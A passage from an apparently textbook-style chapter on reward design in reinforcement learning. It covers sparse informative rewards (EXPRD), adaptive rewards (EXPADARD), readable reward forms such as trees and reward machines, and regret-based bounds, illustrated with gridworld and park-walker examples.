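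The theory doesn't explain this success. The cost can reach about 6.9 per step, so at a discount factor of 0.99 the bound allows a loss of up to 6.9 even with a weight of 0.01, in a task where success is worth at most 1. The averages also cover only three training runs per setting. The cost is about 2.8 even at the goal, so it penalises every step as well as distance, and either effect could have sped up learning. There was no comparison run with a plain distance penalty or a constant cost per step, so we can't tell which did.

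## Making an informative reward sparse enough to read

Shaping with the optimal values gives a learner feedback from the first step, but it assigns a nonzero reward to nearly every wrong action in every state. In a 49-cell grid with four actions, an engineer checking this reward would have up to 196 numbers to read. EXPRD (explicable reward design), which Devidze and colleagues introduced in 2021, lets a designer limit how many states have nonzero rewards and then find the reward that helps a learner most within that limit.

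The designer here is a teacher who has already solved the task. The teacher knows the optimal value of every action and the original reward, which is non-zero only in a few goal states. They now need to write a reward that lets someone else learn the solution quickly.

### The three requirements

EXPRD requires sparseness, invariance and informativeness. It measures sparseness by counting the states in which at least one action has a non-zero reward. A budget $B$ limits the number of these states, not counting goal states. Each rewarded state may have a different reward for each action, so with four actions, one goal and a budget of 5, there are still up to 24 numbers to read.

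Invariance requires only that every policy optimal for the designed reward is also optimal for the original one. Some policies optimal for the original reward may not be optimal for the designed one, because the designed reward can break ties between equally good policies. This requirement is weaker than what potential-based shaping guarantees, so the teacher has more rewards to choose from.

To enforce this, the teacher picks an optimal policy $\pi_\dagger$ (or several) and requires, in every state,

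$$Q^{\pi_\dagger,\hat R}(s,\pi_\dagger(s))-Q^{\pi_\dagger,\hat R}(s,a)\ \ge\ \min_{a'}\,g(s,a')$$

for every action $a$ that was suboptimal under the original reward. Here $g(s,a')$ is the original optimality gap, and the minimum covers the suboptimal actions in that state. This is a margin in action value that varies from state to state. The designed reward has to separate right from wrong at least as clearly as the original reward separated the best wrong action from the right one.

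Actions that originally tied with the target policy's action also need a constraint. In Devidze's matrix form, they may tie with it again but not exceed its value. Otherwise, a bonus on a tied action could raise the value of its state enough to make a wrong action leading there optimal.

### Measuring how early a reward helps

For informativeness, Devidze and colleagues look at how an action compares with the target's when the agent counts only the rewards of the next few steps. The $h$-step action value adds up the immediate reward and the next $h$ rewards, assuming the agent follows the target policy after its first action:

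$$Q_h(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{h}\gamma^t\hat R(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\ a_0=a,\ \pi_\dagger\Big]$$

The $h$-step optimality gap is $\hat g_h(s,a)=Q_h(s,\pi_\dagger(s))-Q_h(s,a)$. At $h=0$ only the immediate reward counts, and as $h$ grows the gap approaches the ordinary one. The teacher picks a set $H$ of horizons and scores a reward by

$$I(\hat R)=-\sum_{h\in H}\ \sum_{s}\ \sum_{a}\ \max\big(0,\ g(s,a)-\hat g_h(s,a)\big)$$

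where the last sum covers the originally suboptimal actions. This is a hinge loss, which penalises a gap for being too small but gives no credit for a surplus. The best possible score is zero.

Suppose the park keeper has closed the lawn, and the path now has three stages, A, B and C. At each stage the walker can go forward or back, and going back at A means staying put. Going forward from C ends the walk with a reward of 10, and no other move earns a reward. At a discount factor of 0.9, A, B and C are worth 8.1, 9 and 10.

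| Stage | Original gap | $h=0$ | $h=1$ | $h=2$ | $h=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 0.81 |
| B | 1.71 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1.71 |
| C | 1.90 | 10 | 10 | 1.90 | 1.90 |

A walker who looks only at the immediate reward ($h=0$) sees no difference between forward and back at A or B, which gives shortfalls of 0.81 and 1.71. With one more step of foresight ($h=1$), the walker can tell them apart at B but not at A, so only the 0.81 shortfall remains. There are no shortfalls from $h=2$ onwards, so the original reward scores $-(0.81+1.71+0.81)=-3.33$ over these four horizons.

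Shaping the reward with the optimal values gives 0 for going forward at every stage, and −0.81, −1.71 and −1.90 for going back. A walker who follows the target policy collects 0 over any number of steps, and one who first goes back collects the negative of the original gap and then 0. Every $h$-step gap therefore equals the original gap, and the score is zero. Devidze and colleagues prove that this holds in any task.

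The same example shows why this reward is dense. In a state without any reward, the gap at $h=0$ is 0, so reaching the maximum at that horizon requires a non-zero reward in every state where some action is a mistake.

### Where the requirements conflict

If the teacher can assign a reward to every state and make the rewards large enough, it can achieve both informativeness and invariance, because the shaped reward satisfies the invariance condition and scores zero. The two goals start to conflict when the teacher has to leave most states without a reward.

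Suppose the path has four stages, A to D, with the goal reward at D, and the keeper may reward one other stage. A bonus for going forward at B also helps at A, because a walker at A who looks one step ahead can see it. But it also makes B a better place to return to. Each point of bonus raises the value of turning back at C by 0.9 and leaves the value of going forward there unchanged, so the gap between them falls below its original 1.71. The bonus that made the walker circle had the same effect, but stronger.

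The keeper could cancel the effect by charging for turning back at C, but that uses up a second state. They could also raise the goal reward, by about 5.3 points for every point of bonus, unless it is already as large as the rules permit. (In the experiments described below, it was.)

A penalty for going back at B avoids the problem. An agent that follows the target policy never incurs it, so no value changes along the route and invariance is preserved. For the same reason, the penalty gives no guidance at A, however far ahead the agent looks. Penalties help only in the states that carry them. A bonus can help in several earlier states but may attract the agent back, so a sparse reward has to get its early feedback from bonuses the agent can't exploit.

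### Choosing the rewarded states

Given a set $Z$ of states to reward, the teacher finds the best reward values by maximising $I(\hat R)$ subject to the invariance condition, zero reward outside $Z$ and the goal states, and a limit $R_{\max}$ on the size of any reward. As in the minimum-change program, fixing the target policy makes every action value linear in the rewards. The hinge terms are then concave, so a standard solver finds the global maximum. A solution always exists, because the original reward satisfies all the constraints.

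Choosing $Z$ is the hard part. With 48 cells besides the goal and a budget of 5, there are 1,712,304 possible sets. Devidze and colleagues add one state at a time:

1. Start with rewards in the goal states only.
2. For each remaining state, solve the concave program with that state added.
3. Keep the state that improves the score most.
4. Repeat until the budget is used up, and return the best reward for the chosen states.

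For a budget of 5, this takes 230 programs. A teacher with views about which states matter can add a term $\lambda D(Z)$ to the objective, where $D$ measures the quality of the set of states $Z$. The choice is fully automatic at $\lambda=0$, and the teacher's preferences determine it when $\lambda$ is very large.

A greedy search can go wrong when two states are useful only together, since neither looks attractive alone. Devidze and colleagues bound the damage. Let $f$ be the improvement over the best reward that uses goal states only. Then

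$$f_{\text{greedy}}\ \ge\ (1-e^{-\nu})\,f_{\text{best}},\qquad \nu=\kappa\,\frac{m}{M}\cdot\frac{d_{\min}^2}{d_{\max}^2+d_{\min}^2}$$

Here $m$ and $M$ are the smallest and largest curvature of the criterion after the teacher subtracts a small multiple of the reward's squared size. The value $d_{\min}$ is the criterion's smallest slope among states that don't yet have a reward, and $d_{\max}$ is the largest slope remaining among states that do. The factor $\kappa$, which is at most 1, measures how far a new state's reward can move before it hits a constraint.

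In the ideal case, $\nu$ is 1 and the greedy choice achieves at least 63% of the best improvement. If the two slopes are equal, $\kappa=1$, and $M$ is ten times $m$, this guarantee drops to about 5%. The assumption about $d_{\min}$ is also demanding, because it requires every unrewarded state to offer some improvement. A state whose gaps are already wide enough offers none, which reduces the guarantee to zero.

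The theorem also requires a criterion without sharp corners, and the hinge loss has one where a gap becomes wide enough. The theorem therefore does not appear to cover the criterion Devidze and colleagues used in their experiments. It gives conditions under which adding states one at a time is sensible, but the evidence that the method works comes from the experiments.

### Grouping states in a large environment

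The program has one unknown for every action in every state, so it becomes too large in big environments. Devidze and colleagues first group similar states. They average the rewards and transition probabilities within each group, run EXPRD on the smaller model, and give every original state the reward of its group.

If the grouping meets certain conditions, a policy that is optimal under the resulting reward loses at most

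$$\frac{2\epsilon_R}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)^3}$$

of original value. Here $\epsilon_R$ is the largest difference in reward between two states in the same group, and $\epsilon_T$ is the largest difference in their probabilities of reaching each group, added up over the groups. The powers of $1-\gamma$ make this bound very loose. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a largest reward of 10, as in the experiments, an $\epsilon_T$ of only 0.001 already permits a loss of 38, in a task where no policy can earn more than 10. The bound is informative only when the states in a group behave almost identically.

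### What the agents learned

Devidze and colleagues tested EXPRD on two navigation tasks. The first, ROOMSNAVENV, is a grid of 49 cells divided into four rooms, with openings between them. The agent gets a reward of 10 for moving right from the goal cell in the far corner, which ends the episode, and 0 for everything else. A tenth of the time, the environment replaces the agent's action with a random one. The agent trained on the designed reward using Q-learning, in episodes of at most 50 steps. The researchers measured its performance with the original reward and averaged the results over 40 runs.

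The table gives the number of rewarded states (including the goal), the informativeness score, and how many episodes the agent needed to reach 75% and 95% of the total expected reward.

| Reward | States with reward | Informativeness | Episodes to 75% | Episodes to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | −0.156 | 6,752 | 20,570 |
| Hand-made, five states | 6 | −0.112 | never | never |
| EXPRD on the same five states | 6 | −0.107 | 773 | 14,252 |
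| EXPRD, three states of its own choice | 4 | −0.084 | 474 | 1,514 |
| EXPRD, five states of its own choice | 6 | −0.071 | 280 | 822 |
| EXPRD, all states | 49 | 0 | 48 | 90 |
| Shaped with the hand-made reward's values | 49 | −0.080 | 79 | 146 |
| Shaped with the original optimal values | 49 | 0 | 5 | 15 |

The hand-made reward from the previous section gave 1 for the best action and −1 for the others in five cells. With it, the agent learned faster at first, reaching 25% of the expected reward after about 1,010 episodes, compared with 1,688 under the original reward, but it never got much further. In at least one cell, the action that looked best under the hand-made reward was worth 4.8 less than the truly best one, a large loss when the goal is worth 10.

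EXPRD made this reward good enough for the agent to learn the task by changing only its values, not the cells it was placed on. The agent reached 75% almost nine times sooner than under the original reward, but it took 14,252 episodes to reach 95%, not much better than the original 20,570. When EXPRD also chose the cells, the agent reached both levels sooner with three cells than with the teacher's five. The teacher had picked the four openings between rooms and the centre of one room. EXPRD also picked openings, without being told about them, so the teacher's intuition was at least partly right.

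Sparseness also slows learning. With five extra states, learning is about 25 times faster than with the original reward, but still about 55 times slower than with full shaping. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on who has to read the reward. For a robot that nobody will ever debug by looking at its reward, full shaping is plainly better, because this teacher already knows the optimal values.

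Using the hand-made reward's own optimal values as the shaping potential also worked well, even though the hand-made reward itself misled the agent. This is possible because potential-based shaping can't change the optimal policies, whatever the potential. However, the resulting reward is dense, and computing it requires first solving the task that the hand-made reward defines.

The informativeness score predicts learning speed only roughly. Shaping with the hand-made values scores slightly worse than EXPRD with five states, but the agent learned more than five times faster with the hand-made values. EXPRD with all states and full shaping both score zero, but the agent took 90 episodes to learn with EXPRD and 15 with full shaping. This is probably because the criterion used horizons of 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 in this experiment, which left out the immediate reward, and full shaping makes the immediate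 reward correct in every state.

The figures also come from a variant of the criterion that counts one wrong action per state instead of adding up all of them. Devidze tried five other versions and two other sets of horizons and still obtained effective rewards, so the result doesn't depend on one particular formula. All of these results come from a single small grid and one kind of learner.

The second task, LINEKEYNAVENV, is the previous section's task of carrying a key along a line, with the same coarse model of 40 states. EXPRD greatly improved learning, as shaping did, both with a budget of five groups and with all 40. The result held when the agent saw the line in finer detail and, somewhat more weakly, when the agent used a neural network and treated its position as a continuous number.

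The theorem's conditions don't hold in this task. A move lands somewhere in an interval 0.02 wide, while the coarse model spreads the landing point over segments of 0.05. The method worked anyway, which suggests that the conditions are much stricter than necessary.

With five groups, EXPRD put a large positive reward on picking up the key. This fits the analysis of bonuses above. A large bonus is safe here because the agent can't put the key down and pick it up again to collect more reward. Events that can happen only once in an episode are good places for a sparse reward.

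### Whether a sparse reward is readable

Sparseness is a convenient proxy for readability because a program can count the states with non-zero reward, and an optimisation problem can include a limit on that number. But several of the sparse rewards in the examples so far are hard to understand.

The keeper's bonus of 3 for stepping onto the path is a single change, and many people would read it as encouragement to take the path. To see that the walker will go in circles, they would have to work out the value of turning back at W. In the grid world of Ma and colleagues, one edit at the goal changed the agent's whole route, though the edit itself doesn't specify a route. A reader understands a reward when they can tell what an agent will do with it, and counting the reward's entries does little to show whether they can.

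Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, give a driving example with three outcomes. A successful trip is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A driver who succeeds on nine trips out of ten and crashes on the other earns $0.9\times10-0.1\times50=4$ per trip on average, so the reward favours that driver over one who stays parked, even though the numbers look cautious.

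Some dense rewards are also easy to read. Ng and colleagues shaped the reward in a grid task, using the negative of the estimated number of steps to the goal as the potential. The resulting reward is non-zero almost everywhere, but one sentence is enough to explain the potential. A designer who uses shaping can therefore show people the potential instead of the reward table.

### Trees and stages

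Other researchers make a reward readable by limiting its form instead of the number of non-zero entries. Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, write the reward as a decision tree. Each branching point tests whether one measurement, such as position or speed, reaches a threshold. Each leaf assigns the same reward to every state-action pair that reaches it.

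For the key task, a designer might write a reward that checks first whether the agent has the key and then whether it has passed 0.9 on the line. The agent gets −2 per step without the key, −1 with the key but short of 0.9, and 0 once it has the key and has passed 0.9. In the 40-state model this reward is non-zero in 38 states, so it is nearly as dense as possible by Devidze's count, but it can be written as a tree with only two questions and three numbers.

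Bewley and Lecue learn the tree from people's judgements. A person watches pairs of recorded episodes and indicates which one is better. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It estimates an overall score for each recording from the comparisons.
2. It spreads that score evenly over the recording's time steps.
3. It sets each leaf's reward to the average over the steps that fall into the leaf.
4. It splits a leaf wherever a new question would improve the fit most, until the tree reaches its maximum size.

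Spreading the score evenly is crude. If a recording is good because of its last second, every earlier step shares the credit. But it lets the designer trace each change in the tree to the judgements that caused it, which helps when the agent behaves oddly. Restricting the reward to a tree also seems to reduce performance only slightly. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) found that learned trees were broadly competitive with neural networks on difficult tasks with many measurements, and coped well with scarce or corrupted feedback.

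A reward written as a tree does not necessarily preserve the optimal policies, and Bewley and Lecue's setting has no original reward to compare it with. But a teacher who has an original reward can combine a tree with EXPRD's program. Once the questions in the tree are fixed, the reward is linear in the leaf values, so the program stays concave and has one unknown per leaf. Devidze uses a tree this way in EXPADARD, a later version of EXPRD that adapts to the learner. If the tree is too coarse to express the original reward, the program may have no solution.

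A reward machine is a small diagram that divides the task into stages, with a separate reward in each and a rule for moving from one to the next. The key task has one stage for fetching the key and another for reaching the goal. People can read the diagram much like a list of instructions.

Because the machine keeps track of the stage, it can also give a reward only once. Suppose the keeper's machine moves to a second stage when the walker first steps onto the path, and stepping onto the path earns nothing in that stage. A bonus of 3 is now safe. At the start, the path is worth 12 and the lawn 10. At W, going forward is worth 10 and turning back is worth at most 9. The agent has to know which stage it is in, so the stage becomes part of the state.

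Devidze points out that neither trees nor reward machines ensure invariance or fast learning. A reward machine that gives reward only at the end of a long stage leaves the learner without feedback until then. Other researchers have therefore added potential-based shaping to such rewards, to give feedback within a stage without changing which policies are optimal.

### Testing rewards on readers

The best way to test whether people can read a reward is to have them use it. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between reward functions for a small world in which an agent has to manage its hunger and thirst. A good choice reflected an expert's preferences and produced an agent that performed well. The participants saw either the reward functions alone or the functions with a score for each.

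The score compares two rankings of the same set of behaviours, the expert's and the one the reward implies. It is 1 if they agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. In the driving example, an expert who prefers the parked car to the driver who crashes one time in ten would disagree with the reward's ranking of that pair, which would lower the score. When participants saw the score, their rate of picking rewards that led to good performance was 41% higher. They also reported less mental effort, and 82% preferred having the score.

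The study tested only eleven people on one toy problem and did not compare sparse rewards with dense ones. Still, a success rate can rise by 41% only if it starts at about 71% or lower, so even specialists misjudged the rewards fairly often when they had only the functions. Potential-based shaping leaves the score unchanged for behaviours with the same starting conditions, so a dense shaped reward gets the same score as the sparse one it came from. A designer with such a score has less need for a reward that people can check by eye.

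Written descriptions also have limits, because people and models can apply the same description rather differently. In an experiment from *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026), 15 people scored language-model responses against objectives written in plain language, with a rubric and examples to help them. Over 400 judgements, their scores had a correlation of 0.497 with a model's scores for the same objectives, where 1 would be perfect agreement. These objectives are about as readable as a goal can be, though they are not rewards in a Markov decision process.

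A more direct test would be to ask people for predictions. *ReShap* (2026) describes such a test for policies, in which participants see a situation from an Atari game and a readable version of the agent's policy, then work out which action the agent will take. Researchers could test rewards the same way by showing people the park with a bonus of 1.5 or 3 and asking where the walker will go. If most people miss the circling, the reward is hard to read, even if it contains few numbers.

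Students have to learn from the reward as well as understand it. Devidze used only software agents in the experiments and lists studies with human learners, for instance in surgical simulators, as future work. A sparse, informative reward could plausibly help people learn faster, but these experiments don't test that.

### Explicable behaviour

*Explicable Policy Search* (Gong and Zhang, 2022) uses the word "explicable" for the agent's behaviour instead of its reward. Behaviour is explicable in this sense when it matches what a human observer expects. In the paper's example, a drone flies in a strong wind that the observer doesn't know about. It could fly a wide curve, which is more efficient, or a zigzag, which is more explicable because it stays closer to the straight line that the observer expects.

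The agent in their method maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\pi}\,\Vert\,p_{H}\big)$$

where $p_\pi$ is the distribution of the agent's trajectories, $p_H$ is the distribution the observer expects, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The observer's expectations depend both on what they think the agent wants and on how they think the world works. Gong and Zhang avoid estimating these separately. They show people pairs of trajectories, ask which one is more expected, and fit a single additional reward to the answers. In a user study with simulated driving, the resulting behaviour was safe, and people preferred it to that of the methods used for comparison.

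Gong and Zhang's additional reward has a different purpose from EXPRD's. It is meant to change the agent's behaviour, so it can make a policy optimal that was not optimal for the task, and nobody needs to be able to read it. Their method also differs from legible motion, where the agent moves so that an observer can guess which of several goals it has, because they assume the observer already knows the goal.

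A readable reward can still produce behaviour that observers find inexplicable. If the keeper fines walkers 1.5 for crossing the lawn, the reward contains one new number and its purpose is obvious. But a passer-by who doesn't know about the fine expects people to cut across, and is surprised when they all walk round. The keeper could make the behaviour explicable by putting up a sign about the fine.

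## Steering an agent while it is still learning

So far the designer has written one reward and kept it fixed during learning. The learner may take a long time to find the target policy and may follow many other policies before then. The designer can estimate how long this will take and, if they can observe the learner, change the reward as the learner improves.

### How often a learner departs from the target

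A learner's regret is the reward that the best policy would have collected on average over $T$ steps, minus the reward the learner actually collected. Rakhsha and colleagues use it to limit how often a learner departs from the target. Suppose the agent maximises its long-run average reward, and the target outscores every other policy by at least $\varepsilon$ under a fixed designed reward. The expected share of steps at which the learner takes an action other than the target's is then at most

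$$\frac{\mu_{\max}}{\varepsilon\,T}\Big(\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}(T)]+2\lVert V^{\pi_\dagger}\rVert_\infty\Big)$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the largest occupancy that any neighbour of the target has in the state where the two differ, and $\lVert V^{\pi_\dagger}\rVert_\infty$ is the largest absolute state value under the target.

The bound follows from the identity behind the neighbour test, in which a margin in score equals a gap in action value times the neighbour's occupancy. The learner therefore loses at least $\varepsilon/\mu_{\max}$ in action value each time it departs from the target policy. These losses add up to the regret, apart from a difference between the values of the first and last states, which the second term covers, so a learner with little regret can't have departed often.

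Suppose the maximum occupancy is 0.2 and the margin in score is 0.1, so each departure loses the learner at least 0.5. Let the regret be $50\sqrt T$ and the state values at most 10. After a million steps the regret is 50,000, so the learner has departed at most about 100,000 times, or 10% of the time. After a hundred million steps the limit is 1%. After 10,000 steps the limit is slightly more than 100%, so it is uninformative.

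The designer needs to know only an upper bound on the learner's regret, not how the learner works. Such bounds exist for some algorithms in small environments, but a designer whose learner is a large neural network usually has no bound to put into the formula.

For agents that discount future rewards, Rakhsha and colleagues count the steps at which the learner takes an action that no near-optimal policy would take. If the target policy is optimal by a large enough margin, these are exactly the steps at which the learner departs from it. A learner that keeps exploring, as the Q-learning agent in their experiments did, never stops departing from the target policy.

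Doubling the margin halves the bound if the regret stays the same. To get this benefit, the designer has to widen the gaps between actions, which takes a larger change to the reward. Doubling every reward doesn't help, because it doubles the regret too.

The larger change may still add up to less in total if the designer leaves the rewards for the target's own actions alone. Suppose a rival action originally leads the target's by 1. Giving the target's action a margin of 0.5 then requires a penalty of 1.5 on the rival, and with a limit of 100,000 departures, the penalties total at most 150,000 points. Doubling the margin raises the penalty to 2 but lowers the limit on departures to 50,000, so the penalties total at most 100,000 points. The actual reduction may be smaller, because larger penalties make the agent lose more reward with each mistake and so can increase the regret.

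### When a fixed reward is too slow

A fixed reward can make the right action best in a distant state, but the learner still has to reach that state. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) compares fixed reward changes with changes that depend on a Q-learner's current estimates. With the paper's fixed design, the number of steps before the learner adopts the target policy can grow exponentially with the number of states, because a learner that explores at random can take that long to try every action in every state. With an adaptive design, the number grows only polynomially, because the designer can first reward the learner for moving toward the states it needs to visit.

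The polynomial result holds only if the designer cares about the actions in only a few states, can make large changes to the reward, and can see the learner's table of estimates. Zhang and colleagues write about an attacker but note that the same framework applies to a teacher.

The exponential figure doesn't apply to every fixed reward. Shaping with the optimal values also gives a fixed reward, and the agent in the four-room grid learned from it within a few episodes. But that reward has to be non-zero almost everywhere. Adaptation is more useful when the designer has to keep the reward simple, because the designer can use a few numbers for different purposes at different times.

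### Fitting the reward to the learner's current policy

EXPRD chooses a sparse reward without observing the learner. *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2024) replaces EXPRD with EXPADARD, in which the teacher repeatedly observes the learner's policy, designs a reward for it and lets the learner train on that reward for a while.

The teacher faces a problem with two levels. At the lower level, the learner turns its current policy $\pi$ into a new one by training on $\hat R$. At the upper level, the teacher picks the $\hat R$ that makes the new policy as good as possible by the original standard:

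$$\max_{\hat R}\ J(\pi_{\text{new}}),\qquad J(\pi)=-\sum_s\mu^{\pi_\dagger}(s)\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,g(s,a)$$

The measure $J$ is the negative of the optimality gap of the learner's actions under the original reward, averaged over the states that the target policy visits. Optimizing $J$ directly would require running the learner's training for every reward the teacher considers.

Devidze and colleagues avoid that by working out the effect of one small training step for a simple learner. The learner has a number $\theta(s,a)$ for each action in each state and picks actions with probability proportional to $e^{\theta(s,a)}$. It then takes a policy-gradient step, which means that it moves these numbers in the direction that most increases its expected reward. The calculation has three parts:

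1. The step changes $\theta(s,a)$ in proportion to $\mu^{\pi}(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)$ times the action's advantage, the amount by which its designed value exceeds the learner's average in that state.
2. Raising $\theta(s,a)$ slightly improves $J$ at the rate $\mu^{\pi_\dagger}(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,[\bar g(s)-g(s,a)]$, where $\bar g(s)$ is the average gap of the learner's present actions in $s$.
3. Multiplying the two and adding up over all states and actions gives the approximate improvement from the step.

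If the learner counts only the immediate reward, the advantage is $\hat R(s,a)$ minus the average designed reward $\bar r(s)$ that the learner now gets in $s$. Leaving out the step size, the teacher's criterion is

$$I(\hat R)=\sum_s\mu^{\pi_\dagger}(s)\,\mu^{\pi}(s)\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)^2\,\big[\bar g(s)-g(s,a)\big]\big[\hat R(s,a)-\bar r(s)\big]$$

A reward is informative if it is higher than average for actions that are better than what the learner does now. The reward counts most in states that both the learner and the target policy visit often, and for actions the learner already tries. The criterion no longer refers to the learning algorithm, so the teacher can use it for other learners, though the derivation covers only the simple learner.

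In a state with two actions, the inner sum simplifies to $2p^2(1-p)^2g$ times the difference between the two rewards, where $p$ is the probability of the right action and $g$ is the gap of the wrong one. For a given gap, this multiplier is largest when $p = 1/2$. If a walker on the three-stage path goes forward half the time at B and nine times out of ten at A, and the walker and the target visit both states equally often, a point of reward difference at B counts about 16 times as much as one at A. The factor would be about 8 if the two gaps were equal, but the gap at B is about twice as large.

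The criterion gives just as little weight to a learner that goes forward only one time in ten. Such a learner needs more help than an undecided one, but a small training step can't change its policy much.

The criterion is linear in the designed reward, so the teacher can maximise it with standard software under linear conditions. One condition is invariance. Writing $\hat g$ for the target's gaps under the designed reward, Devidze and colleagues require

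$$\hat g(s,a)\ \ge\ g(s,a)\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

The gap in value between the target policy's action and each other action must be at least as large as it was under the original reward. EXPRD's condition is slightly weaker because it compares each gap only with the smallest one in the same state. The teacher can also restrict the form of the reward, for example to a decision tree.

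### How fast the method can work

Devidze and colleagues prove a convergence result for a simplified case. The teacher may choose any rewards between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, which need not satisfy invariance or take a restricted form. The learner starts by choosing actions uniformly at random, and in each round it switches to the action with the highest immediate designed reward, breaking ties at random. It chooses an optimal action in every state after a number of rounds proportional to the number of actions, regardless of the number of states.

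The best design in this case sets every reward to either $R_{\max}$ or $-R_{\max}$. Suppose a state has four actions with gaps of 0, 1, 3 and 12. The average gap is 4, so the first three actions, which are below average, get $R_{\max}$ and the last gets $-R_{\max}$. The learner drops the last action, which lowers the average to 1.33, so the teacher penalises the action with a gap of 3. In the third round the average is 0.5, so the teacher penalises the action with a gap of 1, and only the best action remains.

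An action that the learner has dropped has zero probability, so it does not affect the criterion. The proof still requires the teacher to keep penalising that action, because the learner might otherwise take it up again. A round is also more than a single step, because the learner must know the immediate reward of every action in every state by the end of it.

A teacher with this much freedom doesn't need to adapt the reward. They could give $R_{\max}$ to the target's action and $-R_{\max}$ to the others, and this learner would learn the target policy in one round. The theorem confirms that the criterion leads to the right policy, but only tasks where the teacher has less freedom can justify adapting the reward.

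### What adaptation added in the experiments

Devidze and colleagues tested such restrictions on two navigation tasks. The learner was REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that makes actions more likely when high total rewards follow them. Both tasks had a discount factor of 0.95, a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and a limit of 30 steps per episode.

ROOM is another grid with four rooms. The teacher divided it into nine blocks of three by three cells, plus the goal, and had to give every cell in a block the same reward for the same action, which left 40 numbers to choose. LINEK is a version of the earlier task of carrying a key along a line. Its reward had to follow a tree that divides the states into five groups, with one reward for each group and action. With three actions, this left 15 numbers to choose.

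They compared four rewards:

- the original one,
- one that met the invariance condition and had the required form, but didn't maximise informativeness,
- EXPRD's reward, which stays fixed,
- EXPADARD's reward, which changes with the learner.

Every learner started with a uniformly random policy in one setting, and with one of five flawed policies in the other. The learners with flawed policies had a 50% chance of taking a wrong action at various openings between rooms in ROOM, and a 70% chance in various states in LINEK. The results are averages over 40 runs for ROOM and 30 for LINEK.

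EXPADARD's learners reached good behaviour much faster than the others in both tasks. In ROOM, its advantage was larger for the group with different bad habits, as one would expect if adaptation helps. The teacher at first rewarded moves up and to the right, towards the goal, and later its rewards differed between learners.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of adaptation, because EXPRD also uses a different measure of informativeness. A fairer test would compute EXPADARD's criterion once, for a uniform policy, and then keep the reward fixed. Both tasks are also small.

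### Seeing what the learner does

EXPADARD's teacher has to know how likely the learner is to take each action in each state. If the learner is a program, the teacher may be able to read these probabilities directly, but if it is a human student, the teacher has to estimate them from past actions. If a student chooses between two moves about equally often, 25 observations leave a standard error of 10 percentage points, and the student may improve while the teacher is collecting them.

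The weights in the criterion reduce this problem somewhat because they give little importance to states the learner rarely visits, so the teacher has the most data where accuracy matters most. The teacher also may not need to observe the learner very often. In the main experiments, the learner updated its policy every two episodes and the teacher updated the reward every five. Devidze and colleagues also tried updating the reward every 100 and every 1,000 episodes, and found that slower updates reduced the variation between runs without hurting overall performance.

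### How a changing reward can mislead

The invariance condition applies to each version of the reward separately, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a learner that experiences several versions. Two of the keeper's earlier designs show this. Both make the path the best route and have the same optimality gaps.

| Action | First design | Second design |
|---|---|---|
| Lawn | 10 | 10 |
| Path | 1.5 | 10.5 |
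| Forward | 10 | 0 |
| Back | 0 | −10 |

Suppose the keeper uses the second design whenever the walker is at S and the first whenever the walker is at W. Stepping onto the path now earns 10.5, and turning back carries no penalty. Circling forever is worth about 55, while walking on to the far side is worth 19.5, so the walker circles. It would have reached the far side under either design alone.

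The problem comes from mixing the two designs in different proportions in different states. Using the same proportion everywhere would have been safe, because any such mixture of suitable rewards is also suitable. As with changing potentials, a learner that reuses stored transitions can cause this problem by accident. The designer can prevent this by changing the reward only between episodes and recomputing the stored rewards after each change.

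The learner's old estimates can still disrupt its behavior for a while. Suppose the walker is a Q-learner that has fully learned the first design, never explores, and replaces each estimate with the latest figure. If the keeper switches to the second design between episodes, the walker arrives normally in the first episode. In the next, it turns back seven times before going forward again, because its estimate for turning back still reflects the old reward. A designer who changed the reward every second episode could keep disrupting this learner's behavior indefinitely.

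If the designer wants only to speed up learning, small reward changes are safe at any time. Zhang and colleagues (2020) analyze a Q-learner that keeps trying every action and gradually reduces its step size. If the designer changes each reward by at most $\Delta$, the learner's estimates end up within $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ of the original optimal values. The learner therefore still finds the original optimal policy if $\Delta$ is below $\frac{1-\gamma}{2}$ times the smallest optimality gap. In the original park that limit is 0.05, which is too small to give the walker much guidance.

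Little theory covers larger changes. The regret bound doesn't carry over directly, because it compares the learner with the best policy under one fixed reward. Devidze and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive rewards could make learning unstable, and recommend further study of stability and speed.

### Reading a reward that keeps changing

An engineer can read a reward made up of 40 numbers, but a reward that changes during training has many versions. In ROOM, Devidze and colleagues show designed rewards from as late as episode 200,000. With an update every five episodes, the teacher would have produced 40,000 versions by then. Updating every 1,000 episodes would reduce that to 200. An engineer who wants to know why the agent learned a bad behavior has to find the versions that were in use at the time, so the designer needs to keep a record of them.

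The rewards can also confuse the student. In the example with four actions, the action with a gap of 3 earns the highest possible reward in the first round and the lowest possible in the second. The teacher has a sound reason for this, because the action was better than the student's average at first and worse later. But a student who doesn't know this could reasonably conclude that the rules are arbitrary, or that the action was right in the first round and wrong in the second.

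A teacher could explain the principle behind the rewards instead of each value, for example by telling students that points go to whatever would improve on their current play. The teacher could also change the rewards only at visible stages, such as the levels of a game. Either approach would probably help, but these experiments also had no human learners.

### Agents that shape their own reward

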